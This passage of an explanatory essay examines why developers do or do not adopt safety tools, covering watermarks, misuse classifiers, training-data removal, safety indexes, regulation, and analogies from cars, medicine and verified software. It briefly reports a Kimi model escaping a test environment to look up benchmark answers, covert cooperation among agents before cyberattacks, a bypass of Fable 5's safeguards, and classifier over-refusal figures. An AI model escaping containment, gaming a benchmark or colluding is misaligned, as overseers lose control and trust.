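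Suppose a filter would prevent $200 million of expected harm a year, and the developer would bear 5% of that harm, or $10 million. (All these figures are invented.) If the filter costs $24 million a year, the developer won't install it, although installing it would make society $176 million better off. The decision changes if engineers cut the cost to $1 million, or if courts and customers make the developer bear more than 12% of the harm.

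Competition can reverse the decision again. Suppose the $1 million filter also annoys users, and a developer that installs it alone loses $15 million in profit to rivals without one. Installing it now costs $16 million and avoids only $10 million in losses, so no developer wants to be the first. If every developer had to install it, annoyed users could not switch to a rival without one, and each developer would spend $1 million to avoid the same $10 million in losses, so a rule can benefit the companies it restricts. Rivals can also reduce H, because a criminal whom one model refuses may get the same help from another.

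The calculation simplifies how real companies decide. A developer has to estimate H, and the benefit of preventing rare harms is hard to see, as it was for doctors using the chest pain instrument. If the people who run a company also care about harm to strangers, they will accept a higher cost than the formula predicts.

### Drivers and the lane-departure switch

Lane departure systems in cars are a well-measured example of a safety tool that people turn off. They warn drivers who drift out of their lane, and many also steer the car back. They could address up to 23% of fatal crashes involving passenger vehicles, according to *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Drivers bear much of the harm from their own crashes, so they have a strong reason to leave the system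 on.

In the mid-2010s, many drivers didn't keep their cars' lane departure warning on. Researchers checked cars that owners had brought to dealers for servicing. The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (2017) reports that only a third of 184 Hondas had the lane system on, while all but one had forward collision warning on. In a larger sample of 938 cars from nine makers, 51% had lane departure warning on, compared with 99% for blind spot monitoring.

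The lane alerts could go off often in normal driving, when there was no danger, and drivers found beeps more annoying than a vibrating seat or steering wheel. In most models, drivers could silence them with one button. IIHS found much higher use, 86%, in the Volvo XC90, where turning the system off took several steps in a menu.

About eight years later, the institute checked nearly 2,400 cars around Washington, D.C., and found lane systems on in 87% of them. By then just over half of the cars had the switch in a menu, and most makers used vibration or let drivers choose it. Drivers were similarly sensitive to annoyance from speed warnings: 71% left a visual warning on, but only 14% left an audible one on. The lane systems had changed in several ways at once, and drivers may also have become more used to them. The two surveys therefore can't show how much the menu contributed, though the Volvo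 figure suggests that it helped.

A carmaker that moves a switch makes one decision that affects thousands of drivers. An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers has even more control, because users have no switch to turn off its safety tools. But some developers release open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, and people who run these models themselves can leave out any filter that is separate from the model.

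The four AI safety tools below differ in who pays for them and who can remove them:

| Tool | Who bears most of the cost | Who can remove or avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | The developer, if users leave | A user who has another model reword the text |
| Misuse classifier | The developer, and users with harmless requests it blocks | The developer, or anyone running an open-weight model |
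| Removal of dangerous training material | The developer, and users who wanted the lost ability for good purposes | Someone able to retrain the model |
| Published safety testing | The developer | The developer |

### Text watermarks

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of one. A watermark uses a secret key to slightly change these choices. In a simplified scheme, the key marks half of the possible tokens as favoured at each step. About half the tokens in human text will be favoured, or around 200 in a 400-token passage. If the watermark raises the rate to 60%, the passage will contain about 240. Fewer than one in 10,000 human passages of that length would reach 240 by chance, so someone with the key can be fairly confident that such a passage is watermarked. A 25-token passage would contain about 15 favoured tokens with the watermark and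 12 or 13 without it, which is too small a difference to show that the passage is watermarked.

OpenAI had a working watermark for about two years without releasing it. *4th August 2024* (Willison, 2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the company's internal documents. In an April 2023 survey that OpenAI commissioned, people worldwide supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. In a separate survey that month, 69% of ChatGPT users thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. As BGR notes, that question specified that rival chatbots would not have one.

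Both groups may have answered in their own interest, since teachers and readers would benefit from detecting AI text and the users would be the people detected. The competitive condition also makes the second survey a close match for the $15 million loss in the example above. If every chatbot had a watermark, some of the 30% might have had no reason to leave. However, people often exaggerate in surveys how readily they would change their habits, so OpenAI would probably have lost fewer than 30% of its users.

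OpenAI gave other reasons for not releasing its detector. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* quotes the company as saying that the method was "highly accurate" and survived some paraphrasing, but was trivial to evade by translating the text or having another model reword it. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also worried about stigmatising people who use AI to write in English as a second language, but thinks the likely loss of users was the main reason. The survey results make that plausible, but a tool that catches only careless cheats also prevents less harm, which would weaken the case for adoption even without rivals.

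Google, by contrast, uses its SynthID watermark on text from its Gemini models. In 2024 it published an experiment covering nearly 20 million Gemini responses, in which users rated watermarked and ordinary text almost equally. This is good evidence that a watermark need not make the writing worse, but it doesn't show how users would react if a teacher or employer could check their work. Google has also released the text method for other developers to use, but a detector needs the right key, so each company's watermark usually identifies only that company's text. Someone who wants to avoid detection can choose a model without a watermark.

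### Misuse classifiers

A misuse classifier is a smaller AI system that monitors conversations with the main model and blocks dangerous ones, such as requests for help making a biological weapon. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed, and has published figures for their costs over several versions.

The prototype in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) resisted thousands of hours of attacks, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing. An improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version increased the computing required by 23.7% and led the model to refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++*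 (2026), the technical paper on its successor, states that these drawbacks "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier system.

The successor works in two stages. In every conversation, a simple program reads internal numbers that the main model produces as it answers. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated them. Only suspicious conversations go to a larger classifier, which examines the question and the answer together. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because a flagged conversation gets a second check instead of a refusal.

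This design reduced the extra computing to about 1% and refusals of harmless requests to 0.05%. For a developer that spends $100 million a year on computing, the filter's annual cost would fall from nearly $24 million to about $1 million, enough to reverse the decision in the earlier example. Security also improved. In 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours, Anthropic's testers found one serious weakness and no single method that worked across many dangerous questions. Real attackers may be more persistent or try other methods, so these results call for the same caution as an expert system's results on its developer's own cases.

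Even if a classifier wrongly refuses only 0.05% of harmless requests, most of its refusals could be mistakes. Suppose that ten requests in a million are dangerous (an invented figure) and the classifier blocks all ten. It would also block about 500 harmless ones. Nobody would notice the attacks it prevented, and nearly all the users who noticed the classifier would be people it had wrongly refused.

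The burden on users grew again when Anthropic launched a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. Its safeguards blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. An update in August reduced these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

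Users faced other drawbacks too. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic required 30 days' retention of all traffic, which could be a problem for customers with confidential data. It also gives Anthropic's estimate that safeguards diverted requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate varied widely between users, since a novelist might never trigger the safeguard, while a biologist could have triggered it every day in the first weeks.

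In September 2026, Anthropic published a rare direct measurement of how much capability a model loses to safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards, and that only approved users can get Mythos. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of 66 technical tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that the cybersecurity safeguards intervened and caused the gap, even though none of the tasks involved cybersecurity.

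The five-point gap was measured with an earlier version of the safeguards. Anthropic counted 60% fewer false alarms with the newer version, so Fable 5.1 users probably lost less than that. Paddo also quotes Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 with its safeguards measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the weaker fallback model answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

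The US government's restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also help explain how strict Anthropic's classifiers became. The government restricted the models soon after their launch, after someone found a way around the safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that they returned in July with a classifier that blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. The restrictions can't explain why Anthropic adopted classifiers in the first place, because it had built them well before.

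According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), by November the company was selling the safeguarded model to everyone and offering the less restricted one to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. This arrangement means the safeguards hinder professionals less if they pass the check. It also makes the classifier commercially useful, since the company says it can offer the model to all users because of its safeguards.

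### Removing dangerous training material

A developer of open-weight models can't rely on a separate filter, so it has to change the model itself. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at hacking as general training increased, though no one had trained it to hack. The company traced the ability to security material in two later stages of training and removed that material from both, but kept ordinary programming tasks.

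Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on the full data. Each model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with up to three attempts per task.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained on the full data | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

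The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without it, the score would have risen by 57 points from Kimi K3 to the released model, and the removal reduced that gain by less than ten points. An attacker who downloads the released model still gets far more help than Kimi K3 would have given. The figures come from Moonshot's own internal test of one kind of hacking.

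Removing the material seems to have hurt the company little in its main market. Moonshot reported that the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). To estimate the effect fairly, we would need the other version's score on the same test. Security workers who want to find flaws in old software also lose some help, although Moonshot argued that open models still benefit them.

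No law required the decision, but Moonshot had reasons to worry about its reputation. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers, and that the White House had accused the company of using banned chips. Two government institutes, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI, had also examined the older model's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) links the curbs to growing fear of AI-powered cyberattacks.

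The removal has limited benefit because an attacker can download DeepSeek's model instead. With the full data, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have scored 90.5% on this hacking test, against 85.7% for DeepSeek's model. The removal therefore kept Moonshot from raising the highest level of hacking ability available in open models, at least between these two. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid raising that level for AI as a whole. The harm prevented is at most the difference between the best model available with the removal and the best available without it, which is about five points on this test.

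### Published safety testing

Developers can also test their models for dangerous abilities and publish the results. This does not directly prevent harm, but it gives customers and governments a reason to reward safer companies. Testing takes staff time and may cause delays, and the developer may have to publish embarrassing results.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has seven experts grade companies on their practices. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the July 2026 edition, covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed. The institute's two-page summary shows that no company failed on information sharing, where the best grade was B+, but four failed on risk assessment, where the best was C+. Companies seem more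 willing to publish documents than to do demanding tests, although the two sets of grades use different indicators and may not be equally strict.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model behaves. They combine the experts' views of testing with their views of company governance and public statements. The institute's reviewers also favour strong safety measures, which may make the grades harsher than other experts would give. Still, being graded seems to encourage some disclosure. In the previous edition, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, five leading companies answered the institute's survey for the first time.

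A newer index, introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), tests the models themselves. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would come first. The score gives refusals more weight and initially covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. The company tested open-weight models without separate safety filters, since an attacker who downloaded one would run it that way.

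Artificial Analysis wants the index to help customers choose a model. It could show them a benefit they otherwise couldn't see. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes another tracker, which showed large differences in how leading models behave when they act autonomously, with open-weight models doing worst. The index and the tracker both appeared in December 2026, too recently to show whether customers will change what they buy.

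### How the earlier causes apply

Poor fit with daily work matters less for these tools than it did for MYCIN or the cancer calculator. A doctor had to decide to use those programs for each patient, while a developer installs a classifier once and it then checks every conversation, so uptake among that developer's users is close to 100% without any effort on their part. The classifier can still waste users' time, for example when a biologist's question goes to a weaker model, and users who are annoyed enough can switch to another company.

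Customers who run an open-weight model themselves are in much the same position as the hospitals, because they have to choose a filter, connect it to their own software, pay for it and assign someone to maintain it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations are adopting policies for responsible AI, but progress is uneven and it is often unclear whether the developer or the buyer should be accountable. An organisation can also have such a policy without having a working filter.

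Developers still have to maintain their classifiers. Anthropic reduced the false alarms about biology by rewriting its classifier's rules with experts' help and retraining it. Customers have to repeat their own tests after such an update. Users' distrust is also still a problem, but they can't ignore a classifier the way doctors ignored the old medical programs. When they see it make mistakes, they complain to the developer, which then has a commercial reason to make it more precise or to weaken it.

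Competition affects the adoption of safety tools much more than it affected the adoption of the medical systems. A hospital that used the Leeds program did not risk losing patients to one that didn't, but OpenAI had reason to expect from its survey that users would switch to rival chatbots if it added a watermark.

### How far voluntary adoption can go

The best reason to expect developers to adopt safety tools voluntarily is that the tools can become much less burdensome. Anthropic cut the computing power its classifiers use by more than 95% in about a year. Carmakers similarly made lane systems less annoying, and far more drivers left them on. Google and Moonshot adopted their tools although no law required it, and neither tool seems to have had much effect on product quality.

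Customers can also push developers to adopt safety tools. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that developers now have to address customers' concerns as well as offer a more intelligent model. But the feedback Anthropic said it was addressing with Fable 5.1 concerned price, data retention and safeguards, and the company responded partly by blocking fewer requests. Customers want protection from harm to themselves but have less reason to pay for preventing a biological attack on somebody else, and cheap, precise safeguards suit them better than strict ones.

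AI developers have a worse record on promises that would hurt their business to keep. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain dangers. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. The calculation predicts this, since a company that pauses alone bears the whole loss while its rivals continue. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

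Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published new or fuller safety frameworks, which set out how a company will test for dangers and respond to them. The institute connects this with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Companies improved the documents that the law would require, but weakened their voluntary pledges to pause. The coming laws could explain this difference, but cost could explain it equally well, because publishing a document is far cheaper than pausing.

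### What the law required by late 2026

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments and report critical incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

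Such laws add the risk of a fine to the cost of going without a tool. Because they also apply to an adopter's rivals, they reduce the cost of losing customers to those rivals. In the earlier example, a developer that was the only one to install the filter would be $6 million worse off. If its turnover were $1 billion, the maximum European fine would be at least $30 million, so a more than 20% chance of paying it would be enough to justify installing the filter. A single Californian penalty of $1 million would be too small to do so. If the developer expected its rivals to comply too, it would install the filter even without the threat of a fine, because the filter would then save it money.

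Both laws leave the choice of tools largely to the developer. Neither names a particular classifier or requires developers to remove hacking material from training data. This avoids making an outdated method compulsory, but it also lets a company comply with a vague plan. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that even the more complete frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

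Watermark rules are more specific. The AI Act requires machine-detectable marks on AI-generated text, images, sound and video, as far as this is technically feasible. It originally set August 2026 as the starting date, but the Commission later proposed giving existing systems longer. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and sound but not text. China has required labels on AI-generated content, including text, since September 2025. A label stored in a file's data can satisfy part of the Chinese rule, but it disappears when someone copies the words into another document. Rules that covered every major chatbot would remove the competitive objection in OpenAI's survey, but not the problem of people rewording the text.

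The United States still had no federal law of this kind in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, each of which would set up a regulator able to block dangerous models. The government was already using other kinds of pressure. It had asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*). A White House body called the Super Intelligence Force had told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. In October it had also assigned an official to set up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

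This pressure can work quickly, as the return of Fable 5 with a stronger classifier shows, but companies may find it hard to plan for. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the White House chose not to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models. Developers therefore don't know which tools will satisfy the standard, and outsiders can't check whether the government applies it equally to rivals.

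Legislation, by contrast, can be too slow to keep up with changes in safety tools. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three bills, would let the government set safety standards and make developers liable for some harm their models cause, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Anthropic replaced its biology classifier about two months after launching Fable 5. A law that specified the original classifier would have required a tool that blocked far more harmless questions than its replacement. Requiring developers to pass regularly updated tests would therefore probably stay useful longer than requiring them to use a particular tool.

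## Verified systems that can do less

A misuse classifier leaves the model it protects almost as capable as before. Another route to safety is to limit the whole system so that somebody can prove or certify how it will behave, but the buyer then gets a system that does less than its rivals. Johnson & Johnson sold American hospitals one such system, Sedasys, which sedated patients for routine examinations of the bowel and stomach without an anaesthesiologist in the room.

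### A sedation machine with built-in limits

Sedasys delivered propofol, a sedative that takes effect and wears off quickly. The drug's American label reserves it for people trained in general anaesthesia, because patients can slip into deeper sedation than intended and stop breathing properly. With Sedasys, a nurse set the dose on the orders of the doctor doing the examination. The machine tracked the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. It cut off the drug if breathing stopped or oxygen fell too far, but it could never raise the dose by itself.

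The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) describes a 2007 randomised trial of 1,000 patients at eight centres. Half had Sedasys, and half had the usual sedatives, which a nurse gave by hand. Among colonoscopy patients, 5% of the Sedasys group had a marked drop in oxygen, compared with 15% of the other group, and the Sedasys group recovered in an average of 2.7 minutes instead of 6.3. In examinations of the stomach, the difference in oxygen loss could have been due to chance.

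Sedation went deeper than intended in 12 of 496 patients with Sedasys and five of 504 without it. This difference could be due to chance, but it concerned the FDA because the staff using the machine weren't trained to manage deep sedation. In May 2009, a panel of outside advisers had voted eight to two for approval with conditions. The FDA still refused approval in early 2010, and the company appealed, according to AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* reports that the American Society of Anesthesiologists, which had complained of a lack of safety data, supported the refusal.

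The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013, but only for minimal to moderate sedation of fairly healthy adults during two kinds of examination. An anaesthesia professional also had to be on site in case of an emergency.

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle began using the machine in September 2014. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) covers the machine's first 2,677 colonoscopies there. Patients spent an average of 31 minutes in the recovery room, compared with 45.6 minutes for patients who had the older drugs the year before. Two patients briefly needed help breathing through a mask, and none had a serious complication from the sedation. Five of the authors had been consultants for the manufacturer, and the study had no complication figures for the earlier patients, but its results agree with those of the randomised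 trial.

Few other hospitals followed. Four were using Sedasys in mid-2015, according to Gizmodo's *Robot Anesthesiologists Lose Their Jobs*, and Johnson & Johnson announced in March 2016 that it was withdrawing the machine.

### Why so few hospitals bought Sedasys

The trial compared Sedasys with the older sedatives, but many hospitals were choosing between Sedasys and an anaesthesiologist. *Anesthesia Use for Colonoscopy Attracts New Scrutiny* (Ready, 2016) reports that the share of colonoscopy patients receiving anaesthesia services rose from about 14% in 2003 to nearly 50% in 2013. Like Sedasys, an anaesthesiologist could give propofol, but could also sedate the patient more deeply.

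Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, blame the machine's limits. It could not raise the dose automatically, its dosing schedule was too slow for short examinations, and moderate sedation did not satisfy patients or doctors. The complaint about speed is easy to understand, since Sedasys took three minutes to deliver the first dose and examinations in the company's early studies averaged only about seven minutes. The complaint about satisfaction is harder to reconcile with the trial, in which doctors preferred Sedasys to the older drugs, but they might not have preferred it to an anaesthesiologist.

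Money probably mattered at least as much. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) reports that Sedasys cut the cost of sedation from $2,000 per procedure to $150 to $200. But much of that saving would go to the insurer or patient who paid for the anaesthesiologist. Lin and colleagues write that American practices had strong financial incentives to keep using anaesthesia services. Hospitals also had to buy J&J's disposable supplies and keep an anaesthesia professional available. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who ran anaesthesia services at the University of Chicago and was preparing to try Sedasys, told Ready he was unsure it would save money.

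The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, a US government summary of the failure, puts more weight on opposition from anaesthesiologists. Their society may have contributed to the delay and the conditions of approval, although the FDA gave its own reasons for both. But after approval the society issued guidelines for using the machine, and Apfelbaum's interest suggests that the profession was not united against it. The restriction to two examinations did not leave too small a market either. Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013) estimated that 15 million Americans were candidates for those examinations.

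The remaining explanations account better for the timing of the withdrawal than for the poor sales. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* records a May 2015 recall, in the most serious class, after disinfection methods not in the instructions damaged the control unit's plastic. The company denied that safety had influenced its decision to withdraw the product. Gapinski, in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, notes that Johnson & Johnson had just announced a restructuring of its device business with about 3,000 job cuts. A company looking for savings has little reason to keep a product that only a handful of hospitals use.

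Virginia Mason's staff programmed ordinary infusion pumps to deliver propofol under the same dosing and safety rules instead of going back to their old methods. They had treated more than 200 patients this way when Lin and colleagues wrote their account. As with the paper forms from the Leeds program, a hospital could keep part of the benefit without the machine. The limits on sedation were evidently acceptable to a hospital that had organised its work around them.

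### What the seL4 proofs cover

The FDA certified Sedasys on the basis of trials. Software developers can sometimes go further by using formal verification. They write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program should do, and prove that the code meets it for every possible input, not just the ones someone has tested.

A well-known example is seL4, a microkernel developed in Sydney. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use the computer's memory and hardware, so a single bug in it can compromise the rest of the system. A microkernel keeps this core as small as possible.

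Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, explain how the proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification states what each operation must achieve, an executable specification states how, and the C code is the program itself. The developers proved that each description allows only behaviour that the one above it also allows:

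behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours of the executable specification ⊆ behaviours of the abstract specification

If the abstract specification never lets a program write to memory without permission, neither does the C code. The developers wrote the proofs largely by hand, and the proof checker Isabelle/HOL checked every step. They later proved security properties, including that one program cannot change another's data without authority. Another proof showed that the compiled machine code matches the C, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

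The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works as described and that the start-up code, some hand-written assembly code and the management of the processor's caches are correct. These assumptions can fail. Spectre, a family of processor flaws made public in 2018, let programs infer secrets from tiny differences in timing, and the proofs did not cover leaks of this kind.

Verification also limited what buyers could get. In 2014 the verified versions ran only on two generations of ARM processor. The version for Intel's x86 processors was unverified, and the multicore version was experimental. A microkernel also leaves files, networking and device drivers to other programs. The proofs do not cover those programs, although the kernel can stop a faulty driver from damaging the rest of the system.

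The proofs did not make seL4 slow. According to its *Fact Sheet*, seL4 is two to ten times faster than comparable systems. The developers made this comparison themselves, but it is plausible because a proof adds no work when the program runs, and they had optimised the C code by hand.

### The labour of writing and keeping proofs

Verifying seL4 mainly required labour. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counts 7,500 verified lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including research and tools that later projects could reuse. At the same rate, the Linux kernel, with more than 30 million lines of code, would take over 80,000 person-years. Because larger systems take so much more work to verify, developers have a strong reason to make verified systems do less.

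The cost is more reasonable for small programs. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post by the seL4 team, quotes an estimate of $1,000 per line for conventional high-assurance software. It puts the cost of seL4 well below that, but at two to three times the cost of ordinary software. The team has an interest in a favourable comparison, but it notes that its figure for an ordinary kernel left out the cost of finding bugs later.

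Proofs need upkeep too. By 2014 the seL4 proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, and the fact sheet now lists 1.3 million lines of proof. Much of this growth came from proving more properties. The developers accept no change to verified code until the proofs pass again, and a change can invalidate a lot of earlier work. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues report that a group of new features, including interrupts, took a few months to design and build, and that repairing the proofs took another one and a half to two person-years.

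XCON's maintainers had the opposite problem, since a new rule could break an old one without anyone noticing until an order came out wrong. With seL4, a change that introduces a fault makes the proof fail, so developers find the fault before it reaches a user. Verification therefore adds work to each change but makes side effects much easier to find, which suits a kernel better than a product catalogue that changes every day.

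seL4's users have mostly been organisations with unusual safety or security needs. Boeing flew an unmanned helicopter with seL4 on board in a US defence research programme, and the Chinese carmaker NIO has built a vehicle operating system on it.

### Why aircraft and trains use verified software

CompCert, a verified compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French institute INRIA, shows why the same limits can suit one industry and put off another. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and a mistake in translation can introduce a fault into the program. Leroy's team proved that CompCert's output behaves as the source program specifies. The proof assumes that the source program is well defined, and it covers translation only as far as assembly code, so a separate tool has to produce the final machine code correctly.

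Testing supports CompCert's proof. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reports faults in every compiler tested, but the few in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not then cover. The researchers used about six years of computer time trying to break CompCert, according to a quotation from them in *Formally verified compilation*, a page by AbsInt, which sells the compiler.

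According to a product sheet from Indes, programs compiled with CompCert run about as fast as those compiled with GCC, a standard free compiler, at its first optimisation level. GCC has higher levels, so a phone app company would lose speed by switching to CompCert and gain little that its customers would notice.

A verified compiler that does less than the best ordinary one can still be an improvement for developers of the most critical flight software, who have often turned optimisation off. They have to show that the machine code does what the source code says, and inspectors could match the two when the code was unoptimised, but the programs ran more slowly. Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues, some of them at Airbus, evaluated CompCert for such software by the longest time a program could take to run. With a verified compiler, developers can optimise the code and rely on the proof.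 AbsInt quotes flight-control researchers in Munich who cut their programs' running time significantly this way.

A verified compiler can also make some tests unnecessary. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the multi function computer new generation* describes CompCert's approval for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft, and explains that checks on the source code can replace some tests of the machine code.

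Railways have used formal verification for even longer. The driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 with safety software that its developers had proved correct using the B method. They generated about 86,000 lines of code from the proved models, and later testing found no bugs in it. The European standard for railway software highly recommends formal methods at its two most demanding safety levels.

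Both industries have reasons to pay for verification. An accident can kill hundreds of people and ruin the company responsible, and a rival can't undercut a certified product by selling an uncertified one. The requirements are also fairly stable and easy to state. A train must not enter a section of track that another train occupies, and this will still be true in 30 years. Few tasks that people give a language model have such a clear definition of failure.

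### Interpretable models

Some researchers doubt that adopters have to give up much capability at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that models simple enough for people to follow are often as accurate as complex ones. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. A model with three rules was about as accurate on data from Florida. It predicts a new arrest within two years for:

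- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such results. Many models often fit the same data about equally well, and a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. Developers may not look for it because finding it takes work and a company can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Simple formulas have done well against experts in areas from parole decisions to medical diagnosis, which supports Rudin's view of this kind of problem.

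The argument is strongest for data in tables, where each column already means something, such as age or number of offences, and much weaker for language and images. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that point to similar examples, but nobody has found readable rules that can do what a large language model does.

Other critics question how useful interpretability is. The philosopher Alex John London points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors used aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and argues that careful testing matters more than explanation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with a model's help. Showing them how a simple model worked made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because there was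 too much information to take in. An interpretable model gives experts a chance to find faults, but busy users may still miss them.

### Proposals for AI with guarantees

*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) argues that today's most capable models can't meet the standard of aircraft or nuclear plants because nobody can guarantee how accurate or consistent they will be. It asks the US government to spend $1.5 billion over five years on systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. Carchidi is right that a higher average score doesn't guarantee accuracy or consistency. But the report also says that language models are largely absent from fields where errors cause harm. Doctors' use of chatbots shows that people sometimes adopt these models without guarantees.

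*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part framework for providing safety guarantees for AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

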